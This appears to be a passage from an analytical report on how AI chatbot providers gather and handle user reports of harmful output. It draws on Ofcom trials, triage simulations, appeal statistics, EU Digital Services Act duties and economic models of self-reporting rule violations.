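Even the three screens more than doubled reporting, although most participants already used video platforms regularly. Ofcom thinks that making people pause may have led them to browse less passively. Participants in the interactive group also clicked "like" over 50% more often than those without a tutorial, and "dislike" twice as often. Reports of neutral clips did not rise significantly.

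The last column shows that even after more than three minutes of practice, 40% of people did not report a clip when Ofcom asked them to. Among those who skipped the clip, the share who said they didn't know how to report fell from 41% without a tutorial to 20% with the interactive one. The share who didn't want to report was 20% without a tutorial and 24% with it.

Participants could not skip the tutorials, and Ofcom did not check whether the effect lasted. The gains would probably be smaller on a real service, where users can usually skip a tutorial and those who most need it may be the most likely to do so.

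Before 2015, Facebook tried to make reporting more useful to the person doing it. Bejar's team worked with teenagers on a set of questions about what was happening, how it made them feel and how strongly they felt it. The team used the answers to offer specific help. At the start of the project, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who began a report about bullying or harassment completed it. By the end, 82% did, even though the new version had more steps.

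The comparison was not randomised, and the later version covered a wider range of problems. The comparison also measured how many teenagers finished the questions, not how many started. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a shorter form is always better. Children complain about too many steps, but they may accept extra ones that lead to help. Frik and colleagues found that AI products did little to address what users gain from giving feedback, so these products have room to improve here.

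### What carries over to chatbots

ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-down button to signal a problem still have to find the safety option behind it. OpenAI could instead use a prompt like Ofcom's that asks them directly whether the answer was dangerous or illegal.

How many reports a direct question would add depends on how many users press thumbs-down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people receive a harmful answer, 50 press thumbs-down and five of those choose the safety option. If a direct question persuaded half of the 50 to report, the provider would receive 25 reports instead of five, but the 950 people who didn't press thumbs-down would never see the question.

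Asking users about safety repeatedly could be a bigger problem than it was in the trial. People also press thumbs-down over a wrong date or a clumsy translation, and some use chatbots constantly. According to Ofcom research covered in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 35% of UK children who use chatbots do so every day. If the safety question followed every thumbs-down, many users would soon dismiss it automatically.

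A provider could follow Ofcom's advice and ask only when a classifier flags the chat as being about a risky subject, such as self-harm. But user reports are most valuable when the classifier has missed something, so it would make sense to ask after a small random sample of other thumbs-down ratings too. This would also help the provider estimate how often its classifiers miss a harmful answer.

Harmful answers can also be harder to recognise than harmful videos. Ofcom's participants could see that a clip was racist, but a user who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about the dose of a medicine has no reason to press thumbs-down. Children may not think of chatbots as a source of harmful content. In a small pilot that Ofcom ran in 11 primary schools in late 2025, none of the 8- to 11-year-olds who recalled seeing certain kinds of harmful content said they had seen it while using AI. Chatbots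 may rarely have shown them any, or the children may not have recognised it.

Privacy concerns may discourage some users from reporting. Reporting a chatbot's answer draws attention to the user's own conversation, whereas a report about a video links to another person's post. This probably matters most in conversations about health, sex or suicide, where a bad answer can do serious harm. The provider could reduce the problem by letting users send a single answer without the rest of the chat, though its reviewers would then have less context.

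A chat has one advantage over a public video, because the user can't assume somebody else will report it. Providers could point this out next to the report button.

The trial of the visible flag applies most directly to shared chats and public chatbots, whose viewers are in much the same position as people watching a video. A report button beside the content should attract more reports than one inside a menu. The button would not help the target of a scam or a fake nude image, who needs a web form that is easy to find from outside the product.

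Prompts and tutorials probably won't produce many reports of deliberate misuse in private chats. A fraudster who gets the email he wanted won't press thumbs-down, so he never sees the question that follows. If the model refuses, he may press thumbs-down out of annoyance, and the provider will receive a complaint about a safeguard that worked correctly.

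## How accurate reports are, and what happens to them

More reports help a provider only if its staff can tell which ones describe real violations and then act on them. Reviewers first sort reports by urgency and credibility, which is called triage. They then investigate, decide what to do and perhaps reply to the reporter. Anyone they sanction may appeal. Each step can go wrong, and much depends on how accurate the reports are.

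### How many reports are correct

Bejar told the Senate subcommittee that, before he left Facebook in 2015, his team knew that "well over 90%" of the issues people reported did not technically break the company's rules. With precision below 10%, the hypothetical chat service described earlier would get fewer than 20 useful reports out of 200, instead of 80.

The figure is more than ten years old, and Bejar gave it from memory. It also depends on Facebook's rules as much as on its users. If Facebook had banned more of the things people complained about, precision would have risen even if people had reported the same things.

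Bejar argues that reports can show real distress even when nobody has broken a rule. In half of the cases teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to his team. A photo of a party, for example, may look harmless to a reviewer even if classmates posted it to taunt a girl they had left out. His team concluded that helping the teenager mattered more than judging the content, and that the best way to measure success was to ask, "Did you get help with what you needed?"

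An AI provider could use both measures. Precision shows how much of their time reviewers spend on real violations. Bejar's question would pick up other problems, such as an accurate answer about a user's symptoms that frightened her badly. The answer may comply with every policy, but the provider might still want the model to word it more gently.

Expert organisations are much more accurate. Point de Contact is a French trusted flagger, so platforms must give its notices priority. According to the EU portal Better Internet for Kids, Point de Contact sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed 28,800 pieces of content (97%). For child protection content, the removal rate was 99.88%.

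A platform may delete what a trusted flagger reports without checking it closely, so some of the removed material may not have been a violation. But this is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 97% and less than 10%. Experts know the law and can leave out doubtful cases. Point de Contact also reports some material that is easy to recognise as illegal, such as images of child abuse, so its reports might be less accurate if they were about a chatbot that writes misleading sales letters.

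### Why precision falls when violations are rare

Even careful people will send mostly mistaken reports if violations are rare enough. Suppose 100,000 people each open a different shared chat. Each viewer has a 10% chance of reporting a chat that breaks the rules and a 0.1% chance of mistakenly reporting one that doesn't.

These rates are close to those in Ofcom's trial of report buttons. In the version with a flag and a prompt, participants reported harmful clips in about 11% of viewings and neutral ones in about 0.1%.

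| Chats that break the rules | Correct reports | Mistaken reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The viewers are equally careful in every row, but precision falls because there are more harmless chats to misjudge and fewer violations to find. In the last row, precision is about as low as at Facebook, although viewers misjudge only one harmless chat in a thousand. Real users probably misjudge more than that, since Ofcom's neutral clips were very easy to judge.

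Better automated detection can therefore lower the precision of user reports, even when users are as careful as before. If classifiers remove most violations before anyone sees them, the service moves down the table. A provider that judged its users only by precision might wrongly conclude that they had become careless.

Preventing mistaken reports helps most when violations are rare. If clearer instructions cut mistaken reports in the last row from 100 to 10, precision would rise from 9% to 50%. The same improvement would barely change precision in the first row.

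### False and malicious reports

Some people send false reports on purpose, or don't care whether their reports are true. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes such a case. Automattic runs the blogging service WordPress.com and receives notices under US copyright law from firms that search the web for copies of their clients' work. In the second half of 2025, it processed 838 unusable notices from one of these firms, Enforcity. According to Automattic, the notices were AI-generated and concerned content that did not exist on its services. Enforcity and a few other firms kept sending such notices after Automattic had repeatedly explained that it did not host the material.

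Automattic suspects, without offering proof, that these firms are paid for each report they submit, whether or not it is legitimate. That would explain their behaviour, because a firm paid per report loses nothing when one is rejected. Automattic still has to spend staff time on each report. Bug bounties avoid part of this problem by paying only for reports that meet their conditions, although they also attract low-quality submissions.

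Other people report content to silence someone. Automattic says lawyers and private individuals have cited the DSA and the EU's data protection law to demand the removal of content they call defamatory. Such claims are hard to judge because a reviewer must decide whether a statement is fact or opinion, and often whether it is true. Some complaints may be justified, but a platform that wants to avoid trouble could delete the content without checking the claim.

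AI providers are open to the same abuse wherever users can report each other. A company could report a rival's custom GPT as fraudulent, or a political group could send hundreds of reports about a chatbot it dislikes. Private chats are safer because outsiders can't see them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* warns that the company may act against people who misuse its complaints process, for example by submitting "manifestly unfounded notices".

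That threat works best against people who send many reports under one name. Someone who uses a new email address for each report has little to lose, and can use AI to word each report differently. Providers could ask for proof of identity, but this would also deter honest people, such as a teenager who is afraid that a classmate will find out she reported him.

### Intake and triage

The reporting process can fail before anyone judges a report. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, examined the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024. Only five explained what users could do about harmful output in general, while six described how to report copyright infringement. Language can also be an obstacle, since OpenAI asks people who contact it under the DSA to write in English. It uses translation tools for messages in other languages, and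 these tools may miss the meaning of a slang insult or a veiled threat.

OpenAI reviews user reports with automated systems and trained experts. A provider that receives more reports than its experts can handle must choose which to examine first. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates this choice with a model that could represent a regulator or a company's own ethics board.

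The simulated organisation receives about 42 reports a month: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced testing and five from experts. It can handle only half of the work they create. Each report has a cost, a potential damage and an "accessibility" between 0 and 1, meaning how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. The last two determine its priority:

*priority = log(1 + accessibility × potential damage)*

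The logarithm keeps a few extreme reports from dominating the ranking. Cebrian and colleagues compared four triage rules, running each 100 times over 15 simulated months. They used the first three months of each run to measure the workload. The table gives averages, in arbitrary units, for the reports the organisation handled.

| Triage rule | Potential damage | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 |
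| Random order | 205 | 8.2 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 |
| High priority, with a mix of risk types | 458 | 9.7 |

Compared with handling reports in the order they arrived, handling the highest-priority reports first tripled the average potential damage addressed per report and raised the cost per report by only 30%. A provider with a long queue would therefore have good reason to do this.

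However, triage might also affect who keeps reporting. Cebrian and colleagues gave each group of reporters an incentive level that changes every month:

*new incentive = old incentive × (1 + speed × (share of reports handled − share expected))*

Suppose, with invented values, that users expect the organisation to handle 50% of their reports, but it handles 20%. If users' incentive to report adjusts at a speed of 0.2, it falls by 6% a month. Starting from 1, it would reach the model's minimum of 0.5 after 12 months.

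In the simulation, experts' incentives rose while those of ordinary users and crowdsourced testers fell. Security and alignment problems became less common, because in the model, handling reports about a problem reduces it. Poor user experience and content moderation problems came back, because only ordinary users report them in the model and no other group made up for the lost attention.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The researchers assigned expert reports a higher potential damage from the start, and they assumed that people lose interest when the organisation handles few of their reports. They also tested the first-come and highest-priority rules on 152,296 ChatGPT conversations with toxic content, and the priority rule picked out the more toxic conversations early. This test could not show whether neglected users stop reporting, because it used ordinary conversations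 rather than user reports.

Real users also don't know how a provider sorts the reports it receives. They know only whether they got a reply and whether anything changed, so a provider that reads every report but rarely replies could discourage users from reporting as much as one that ignores reports.

A provider could limit the damage by setting aside some reviewer time for a random sample of low-priority reports. This would show how many serious violations its triage misses, and ordinary users would get at least some replies.

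Trusted flaggers can skip part of the queue in the EU, but reviewers don't necessarily accept their claims more readily. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* says the company reviews trusted flaggers' material against its terms and policies, "just like all other reports".

### Investigation and decision

According to OpenAI's DSA report for 2024, its investigators first check a report against the company's own rules. They turn to the law only if they find no breach of those rules and the reporter has alleged something illegal. This saves work because the same rules apply worldwide, while laws differ between countries. It also means that investigators may never consider the law a reporter cites.

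According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, reviewers of flagged accounts and conversations look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer review, or dismiss it as harmless or low-risk.

Reviewers can't always tell whether a report is accurate by reading more of the conversation. Suppose someone reports a public chatbot that imitates a named teacher. The chats may show that pupils use it to mock her, or to revise for an exam, but not whether she agreed to be imitated. A reviewer would have to ask her, and would need a way to check that it was really she who answered.

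The action a provider takes can also fail to fix the reported problem. OpenAI's enforcement actions include warning a user, closing an account, blocking a search result and stopping people from sharing a chat or a GPT. These suit reports about other users, but not a report that ChatGPT gave a child dangerous advice, because closing the child's account would leave the model just as likely to give the same advice to someone else.

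A correct report may also have little visible effect at first. In 2024, OpenAI used an automated system that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse. One report might therefore lead only to a warning but count towards a ban months later, and the person who sent it could easily think it had achieved nothing.

### Whether reporters get an answer

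OpenAI says it will tell people who file reports whether it took action as a result, "as appropriate". Its page for UK users says it aims to finish reviewing reports within 10 business days, but will follow up only if it needs more information or has something further to share. Someone who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether reviewers rejected the report, acted on it or never read it.

In a CCDH test in September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl reported 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. The only reply in two weeks came seven days after the reports. According to CCDH, the reply did not address the harmful answers, promise any change to the model or explain how to take the matter further.

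The test is too small to show how often OpenAI replies in general. The reports concerned only two conversations, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single case and replied once. This would also explain why the reply didn't mention a particular report. Two weeks is about as long as the company now allows itself in the UK, so some reviews may have been unfinished.

CCDH campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, and it released its findings while the European Commission was considering whether to place ChatGPT under tighter rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). The timing may have been deliberate. But CCDH published its method, so anyone could repeat the test with more accounts and a longer wait.

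OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the reporting test. After an earlier CCDH test, from August 2025, of what ChatGPT tells teenagers, the company told CBS News that it was still refining how the chatbot could "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations". That reply concerned the chatbot's answers, not what happens when someone reports them.

Ofcom's surveys of children before and after the new UK child-safety rules give a broader picture of what happens after a report, though they cover online services in general. The Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* (2026) reproduces the results that Ofcom published in May 2026.

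| What children said followed their report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The service said it would look into it | 13% | 27% |
| The content came down | 41% | 27% |
| Nothing had happened yet | 26% | 14% |

Children who reported content got a response more often, but services removed less of what they reported. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, calls this a shift towards "process over outcome". Another possible explanation is that services began to remove the clearest violations before children saw them. Children would then be reporting content that less clearly broke the rules, and fewer reports would lead to removal even if reviewers were as strict as before.

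Only about one in eight children who saw harmful content had reported it, so the percentages are based on a small part of the survey, and chance could account for some of the change. The figures also don't show whether the content that stayed up broke any rules.

### What EU law requires

The DSA gives people who report illegal content a right to an answer. Its main duties on handling reports are:

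- **Notices (Article 16):** A hosting service must acknowledge a notice if the sender has left contact details. It must then tell the sender what it decided, without undue delay, and how to challenge the decision.
- **Complaints (Articles 20 and 21):** An online platform must let people challenge its decisions free of charge for at least six months. This includes people whose notices it rejected. They can also go to an independent dispute body.
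- **Abuse (Article 23):** A platform must stop processing notices, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

Large platforms often fail in their duty to send reporters a timely decision with options for redress. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers independent audits of 21 very large platforms and two search engines. On this duty, 43% of the audit reports were negative, the worst result for any duty. Across all duties, 6% of opinions were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. There were also many negative opinions on complaints, trusted flaggers and protection against misuse.

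The right to an answer, and OpenAI's form for Article 16 notices, both existed before the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The designation added duties that could reveal whether OpenAI respects that right, including the annual audits mentioned earlier. If the auditors test OpenAI's replies as they have tested those of other companies, they could examine far more than CCDH's 20 reports.

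The designation also requires OpenAI to assess the wider risks of its service, including harm to children and to people's mental well-being. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the company must do so every year and before it launches features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. OpenAI must also give approved researchers access to data for studying such risks, which they might use to find out how often reports about self-harm lead to action.

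It is less clear how far the new duties cover ordinary chats. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it doesn't search the web for every answer. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The new duties apply only from January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will interpret them.

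A user like CCDH's fictional girl may still have no legal right to a reply, because Article 16 concerns illegal content that a service stores for its users. Advice on extreme dieting may be harmful but legal, and the model wrote it rather than another user. Claude's users don't get the extra protections that depend on a service reaching 45 million monthly users in the EU, since Anthropic put its audience there well below that threshold in the six months to October 2025.

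### Appeals as reports of the provider's mistakes

A user who appeals a ban is also making a report, alleging that the provider made a mistake. Appeals can reveal errors that no one else would notice, because the banned user knows what she was doing and has a strong reason to speak up. For example, a novelist banned for writing about a murder can explain that the victim is fictional.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every rejected appeal was unfounded, about 11% of appeals were justified.

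This doesn't mean that 11% of Anthropic's bans were wrong. The company received only about one appeal for every 29 of its 11.4 million bans in that period, and people who appeal may differ greatly from those who don't. A spammer who runs hundreds of accounts has little reason to contest each ban, which would make unappealed bans more accurate than appealed ones. But some people who did nothing wrong may open another account or switch to a different chatbot instead of appealing.

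The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans, but this is the error rate only if every ban without an appeal was correct. If those bans were wrong as often as the ones people appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number could be anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or outside that range if the reviewers of appeals often make mistakes. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year.

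Many users of AI tools have no clear way to appeal moderation decisions. Gao and colleagues studied 14 tools and found a clearly described appeal process outside the courts for only five. Most of these processes covered account restrictions, not blocked prompts or answers. One image generator, DreamStudio, blurred images it classified as inappropriate and told dissatisfied users to try a different prompt. The researchers also found that users on Reddit were often frustrated because they could neither understand nor contest such decisions.

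Appeals by banned users also reveal only wrongful bans, not violations the provider missed. A fraudster whose account stays open has no reason to appeal, and his victim can do so only if the provider lets her challenge its decision to take no action. OpenAI describes appeals for people it has sanctioned, but its general page on moderation describes none for people whose reports it has rejected.

Anthropic could estimate its error rate by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. If they found 60 mistakes in 2,000 bans, the rate would be about 3%, or roughly 340,000 of the 11.4 million accounts. The reviewers would still need to hear from some of the banned users, because the chat alone may not show why they asked for something.

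## When it pays to report one's own violation

A user who has broken the rules could tell reviewers what the chat doesn't show, but only by putting her account at risk. Economists have studied when rule-breakers are better off confessing, mostly among polluters and tax evaders. The standard model comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They wrote it for public authorities but point out that it also fits private contracts, such as an employer's policy of going easier on staff who admit to stealing. An AI provider's usage policy is also part of a private contract.

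### The basic model

Each person in the model decides whether to commit a harmful act that would bring them a gain of b, which varies from person to person. An authority examines a random share p of people, at a cost of c per examination, and anyone it finds to have committed the act pays a penalty s. The expected sanction, or average penalty for committing the act, is therefore p·s. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average gains and losses, commits the act if b is at least p·s.

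The authority then offers a lower penalty, r, to anyone who confesses, and doesn't examine those people. A violator can pay r for certain or p·s on average, so he confesses when

*r ≤ p·s*

Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 workshops dump waste illegally. The town inspects 10% of the workshops, at $200 per inspection, and fines dumpers $5,000, so a dumper expects to pay $500 on average. If the town lets dumpers confess and pay a $500 fine instead, dumping costs them as much as before, so the same 200 workshops still dump.

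| | Without self-reports | With self-reports at $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops that dump | 200 | 200 |
| Inspections | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of inspections | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Workshops that pay | 20 | 200 |
| Total penalties | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The town saves $4,000 because it no longer has to inspect the 200 workshops that confess. If confessing costs exactly $500, a dumper has no reason to prefer it, but charging $499 would give him one. Deterrence would stay almost the same, because only workshops that gain between $499 and $500 from dumping would start doing it.

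Confessing also replaces the risk of a fine with a certain penalty. If a $5,000 fine would bankrupt a workshop, the workshop might rather pay $600 for certain than face a 10% risk of that fine. The town could then charge $600 for a confession without making dumping any more or less attractive to that workshop.

Handling confessions costs money, though. If collecting a penalty costs d, Kaplow and Shavell's formula for the saving is

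*saving per violator = p·c − (1 − p)·d*

If collecting a penalty cost $50, the town would save $20 in inspections for each dumper but spend an extra $45 on collection, so it would lose $25. Self-reporting saves money only if inspections are expensive or frequent enough for the savings to exceed the added cost of collection.

The saving also depends on how the authority finds violations. If police know about a crime but not who committed it, a confession ends the search. But an officer watching a road for speeders costs the same whether or not some drivers confess.

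An AI provider's classifiers scan chats whether or not anyone confesses, so a self-report saves little work on automated detection. It saves more when staff would otherwise have to investigate. For example, a provider may learn that its model produced a fake nude image but not know which account requested it. In most other cases, the provider would gain more from what the user tells it than from the enforcement work it avoids.

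### Repair, evidence and the risk of detection

Early repair is another benefit of confession. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, studied violations whose damage can be cleaned up afterwards. Firms that report always clean up, while firms that don't report clean up only if the authority catches them. This matters for fake nudes, which may spread further every day. A boy who regrets making one could tell the provider where he sent it while only five people have seen it, whereas quietly deleting the chat would leave the copies in circulation.

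Self-reporting can also reduce the effort people put into hiding violations, because someone who plans to confess has no reason to hide. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) cites later work by Innes showing that firms spend less on avoiding detection when they can self-report.

Punishment may be expensive. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) describes a 1993 model by Malik in which inspections and penalties both cost money and inspectors make mistakes. With self-reporting, the authority inspects firms less often but punishes them more often, so the benefit depends on whether the avoided inspections cost more than the added punishments. An AI provider loses revenue when it bans a paying customer, so it has a reason to answer a confession with something cheaper, such as a warning.

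The right discount for confessing depends on how much evidence there already is against the person. In Kaplow and Shavell's model it is s·(1 − p), the difference between the full penalty, s, and the expected one, p·s. The discount should therefore be large for someone who confesses before the police have any evidence and small for someone they are about to arrest. A provider could apply the same principle by offering a smaller discount to users who confess after a warning.

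People also differ in how likely they are to face punishment. *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Friehe, 2006) models offenders who learn their own risk after the act, for instance by noticing a witness. Only those with a high enough risk confess. Suppose violators' expected sanctions are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the penalty for confessing is $60, the 40% who expect a larger sanction confess. If it is $20, 80% do. Confessions therefore come first from the people the authority was most likely to catch anyway. An AI provider would thus learn least from self-reports about the violations its classifiers are worst at finding.

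A violator can also confess to only part of what he did. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) models a firm that chooses both how much to pollute and how much to admit. Raising the fine for pollution makes the firm pollute less but can also make it hide more. Similarly, a chatbot user might admit to writing one fake review and keep quiet about 40 others.

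The authority can discourage this by continuing to check people who admit only to minor violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in an earlier working paper with the same title, calculate how often:

*share to check = (r for the worst violation − r for the admitted one) ÷ (s − r for the admitted one)*

Suppose violators who confess pay $200 for the worst violation and $50 for a minor one, while a liar pays $1,000 in total if caught. To remove the incentive to lie, the authority would have to check about 16% of people who admit to the minor violation. A serious violator who admitted only to the minor one would then pay $200 on average, the same as if he had told the truth.

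### When an employee and an employer can each report

Violations at work involve at least two parties with something to lose. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) models firms with one employee each, who may gain from doing something that harms his employer and the public, such as skipping safety checks. The employer can prevent this by paying him more when nothing goes wrong, or can tolerate it. After an accident, the authority may audit the firm and punish both employer and employee.

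Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misconduct has a 10% chance of leading to a conviction, in which case the employee would pay $1,000 and the company $9,000. Their joint expected sanction is therefore $1,000. Angelucci and Han find that if both are risk neutral, an employee who confesses should pay nothing and the company should pay the full $1,000.

The company would let the employee confess because keeping him quiet would save it nothing. Its own expected sanction is only $900 if he stays silent, but an employee who can confess and avoid the fine won't run a 10% risk of paying $1,000 without something in return. The company would have to promise to pay his fine, which adds $100 on average and brings its expected cost to $1,000, the same as if he confesses. Forgiving the employee makes misconduct more tempting to him, but it also makes tolerating misconduct more expensive for employers,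 and on balance more of them choose to prevent it.

Angelucci and Han then let employers look for misconduct and report it. In this version, the authority should reduce the company's penalty to its expected sanction of $900 but make the employee pay the full $1,000. The threat of the full penalty deters employees and gives those who have broken the rules a reason to confess before their employer reports them. In real schemes, a company that reports misconduct can often protect the employees involved as well.

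A company that tolerated misconduct might try to abuse this arrangement by getting the evidence from its employee and reporting him, to pay $900 instead of $1,000. Angelucci and Han conclude that the company would lose money, because the employee would want compensation for a fine he could have avoided by confessing, and that would cost far more than the $100 saved.

An AI provider could borrow some of this. If an employee admitted using his company's chatbot plan to write fake reviews, the provider could let him keep his access and give the company a warning. But it couldn't protect his job, and an employee who expects to be fired for confessing faces a large r whatever the provider promises. Keeping his name from the employer might help, unless he was one of only two people who wrote reviews, since the employer could then guess who confessed.

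### A chatbot account as an example

Kaplow and Shavell assume that an authority can fine a violator up to everything they own. An AI provider can refer serious cases to the police, but its own heaviest penalty is usually to close the account. For a user who can easily replace the account, the penalty s is therefore small.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violation has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, and that opening a new free account takes time the user values at $5. The expected sanction, p·s, is 50 cents. He would confess only if the penalty for confessing were close to zero, and even then the time needed to fill in the form might be worth more than 50 cents to him.

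People were replacing banned accounts long before chatbots. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the story of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After members found her out, she told new stories in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that disposable identities, rather than anonymity, make people hard to hold accountable.

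A provider could make a ban more severe by making accounts harder to replace. Friedman and Resnick discuss entry fees, which keep out people who can't afford them or would gain little from joining. They also propose giving each person a single pseudonym that others can't link to their real name. In another arrangement, newcomers get worse treatment until they earn a good reputation. A provider could similarly make new accounts wait two months for image generation. Each of these measures would raise s but also inconvenience honest users.

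The basic model also leaves out that people who report a violation may have to stop when they want to continue. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, studied firms that must report their own pollution. As Heyes explains, a firm that admits its pollution filter is off must also switch it back on, which costs money. A chatbot user who confesses may likewise have to stop, because the provider will be watching. Reviewers may also read his other chats and find more violations.

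These costs can be added to the model. Let a be the value of the account to the user, g the value of the future violations he would give up, and k the cost of reporting, including the extra scrutiny. If a ban would also end his violations, he loses a + g when the provider catches him. He therefore confesses when r + g + k ≤ p·(a + g), which can be rearranged as

*r ≤ p·a − (1 − p)·g − k*

The right-hand side is the heaviest penalty he would accept for confessing. The table shows this penalty for four invented users, each with a 10% chance of detection.

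| User | Account (a) | Future violations (g) | Reporting and scrutiny (k) | Heaviest acceptable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user who broke a rule once | $5 | $0 | $2 | −$1.50 |
| Translator who broke a rule by accident | $500 | $0 | $10 | $40 |
| Translator who wants to do it again | $500 | $100 | $10 | −$50 |
| Fraudster who can't replace his account | $500 | $1,000 | $10 | −$860 |

A negative number means the provider would have to pay the user to confess. Only the accidental violator would confess if it meant a real penalty, such as a short suspension that cost her $30 of work. Even with a complete amnesty, the fraudster would confess only if his chance of detection were above 67%.

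If the fraudster could open a second account, he would lose less by confessing, because he could carry on there. But he could do the same after a ban, so he would have little reason to confess.

### Who might still confess

Accidental violators are the most promising source of self-reports, because they weren't planning further violations that reporting would make them give up. Someone might use a chatbot to write a parody of a bank's advertisement and then discover that people are forwarding it as a real offer. He may want help stopping it more than he fears a warning. However, Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people don't know they have broken a rule, and no reduction in the penalty will persuade them to report it.

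Users like the translator, who have valuable accounts in their own names, have more to lose from a ban. Years of saved work or a business built around one account would raise s. A provider's ability to recognise a banned customer who returns under another email address would also raise it.

People with hijacked accounts have the best reason to report. They did nothing wrong, and reporting may get their accounts back before the provider bans them for what the hijacker did. They are technically reporting another person's violation, but to the provider it looks like the account holder's own until someone explains.

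Organisations may confess because they fear something worse than a ban. If a company's chatbot has given customers fraudulent advice, a former employee could tell a journalist, or a customer could sue. These possibilities raise both p and s, so the company may prefer to tell the provider first. But it might hesitate, because a written confession could later be used as evidence in court.

Some people confess without calculating whether they will benefit. Heyes notes that statistical models of reporting typically predict some reports even with no enforcement, and that some firms seem to be honest as a matter of routine. Heyes also discusses work by Frey suggesting that people may become less willing to do something voluntarily when an authority tries harder to force them. A provider that threatened to ban users for failing to confess might therefore lose some voluntary reports.

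Even users in these groups need to know what will happen if they confess. OpenAI doesn't list confessing among its factors for choosing a sanction, so a ChatGPT user may reasonably assume that confessing brings the full penalty. In that case r equals s, and confessing makes sense only if detection is certain. She may also worry that her confession will count against her if she breaks a rule again. She also doesn't know p, the chance that the provider will catch her, and if she underestimates it, she may stay silent even when confessing would greatly reduce her penalty.

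### Whether leniency invites violations

The usual objection to an amnesty is that people will break rules more freely if they face little punishment for confessing. Kaplow and Shavell's model supports this when the sanction for confessing (r) is well below the expected sanction for staying silent (p·s). Suppose the expected sanction is $50, which would deter a user who stands to gain $20 from a violation. If the provider forgives everyone who confesses, he can commit the violation, confess and keep the gain. He also keeps what the AI produced. For example, a tenant who used a chatbot to forge a reference from a landlord still has the letter after he confesses.

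A provider could reduce this problem by forgiving only people who help undo the damage, which in the tenant's case would mean withdrawing the letter. It could also forgive each person only once, but that works badly if people can open new accounts and be forgiven again. An amnesty limited to violations committed before its announcement can't encourage those violations, but users who expect another amnesty may feel freer to break the rules in the meantime.

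In Livernois and McKenna's model, lower fines for breaking a pollution limit can lead more firms to keep to it. Heyes explains that if the fine is too high, firms whose pollution filters are off won't report it, and more filters will stay off. The authority needs to penalize concealed violations much more heavily than admitted ones. AI providers have less room to do this when users can easily replace their accounts, because the penalty for concealment is already low.

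Too much leniency can undo the benefit. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Masaki Iwasaki, describes a model in which a manager may commit a crime and a board may investigate and report it. Smaller fines for companies that report give the board more reason to look for crimes, but they also cost the manager less, because she owns shares.

Suppose a $10 million fine would reduce the value of the manager's shares by $100,000, and the chance of detection is 20%. Her expected loss is $20,000. If cutting the fine to $6 million raises the chance of detection to 50%, her expected loss rises to $30,000. If the fine is cut to $1 million and the chance stays at 50%, her expected loss falls to $5,000. These invented figures leave out the risk of prosecution, which rises with the chance of detection. Iwasaki finds that, within a certain range, lowering the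 company's penalty first makes crime less likely and then more likely again.

A well-designed self-reporting scheme might also lead an authority to accept more violations. Rablen and Samuel find that self-reporting always makes society better off in their model, but that it can lower compliance, depending on how competitive the market is and how inspection costs vary with firm size. With self-reporting, the authority inspects only firms that don't confess. A firm deterred from breaking the rules has nothing to confess, so each one adds to the number the authority may have to inspect, and the authority may choose to deter fewer. An AI provider that used self-reports to cut its review staff could make a similar choice, although its savings would not necessarily benefit the people its users harm.

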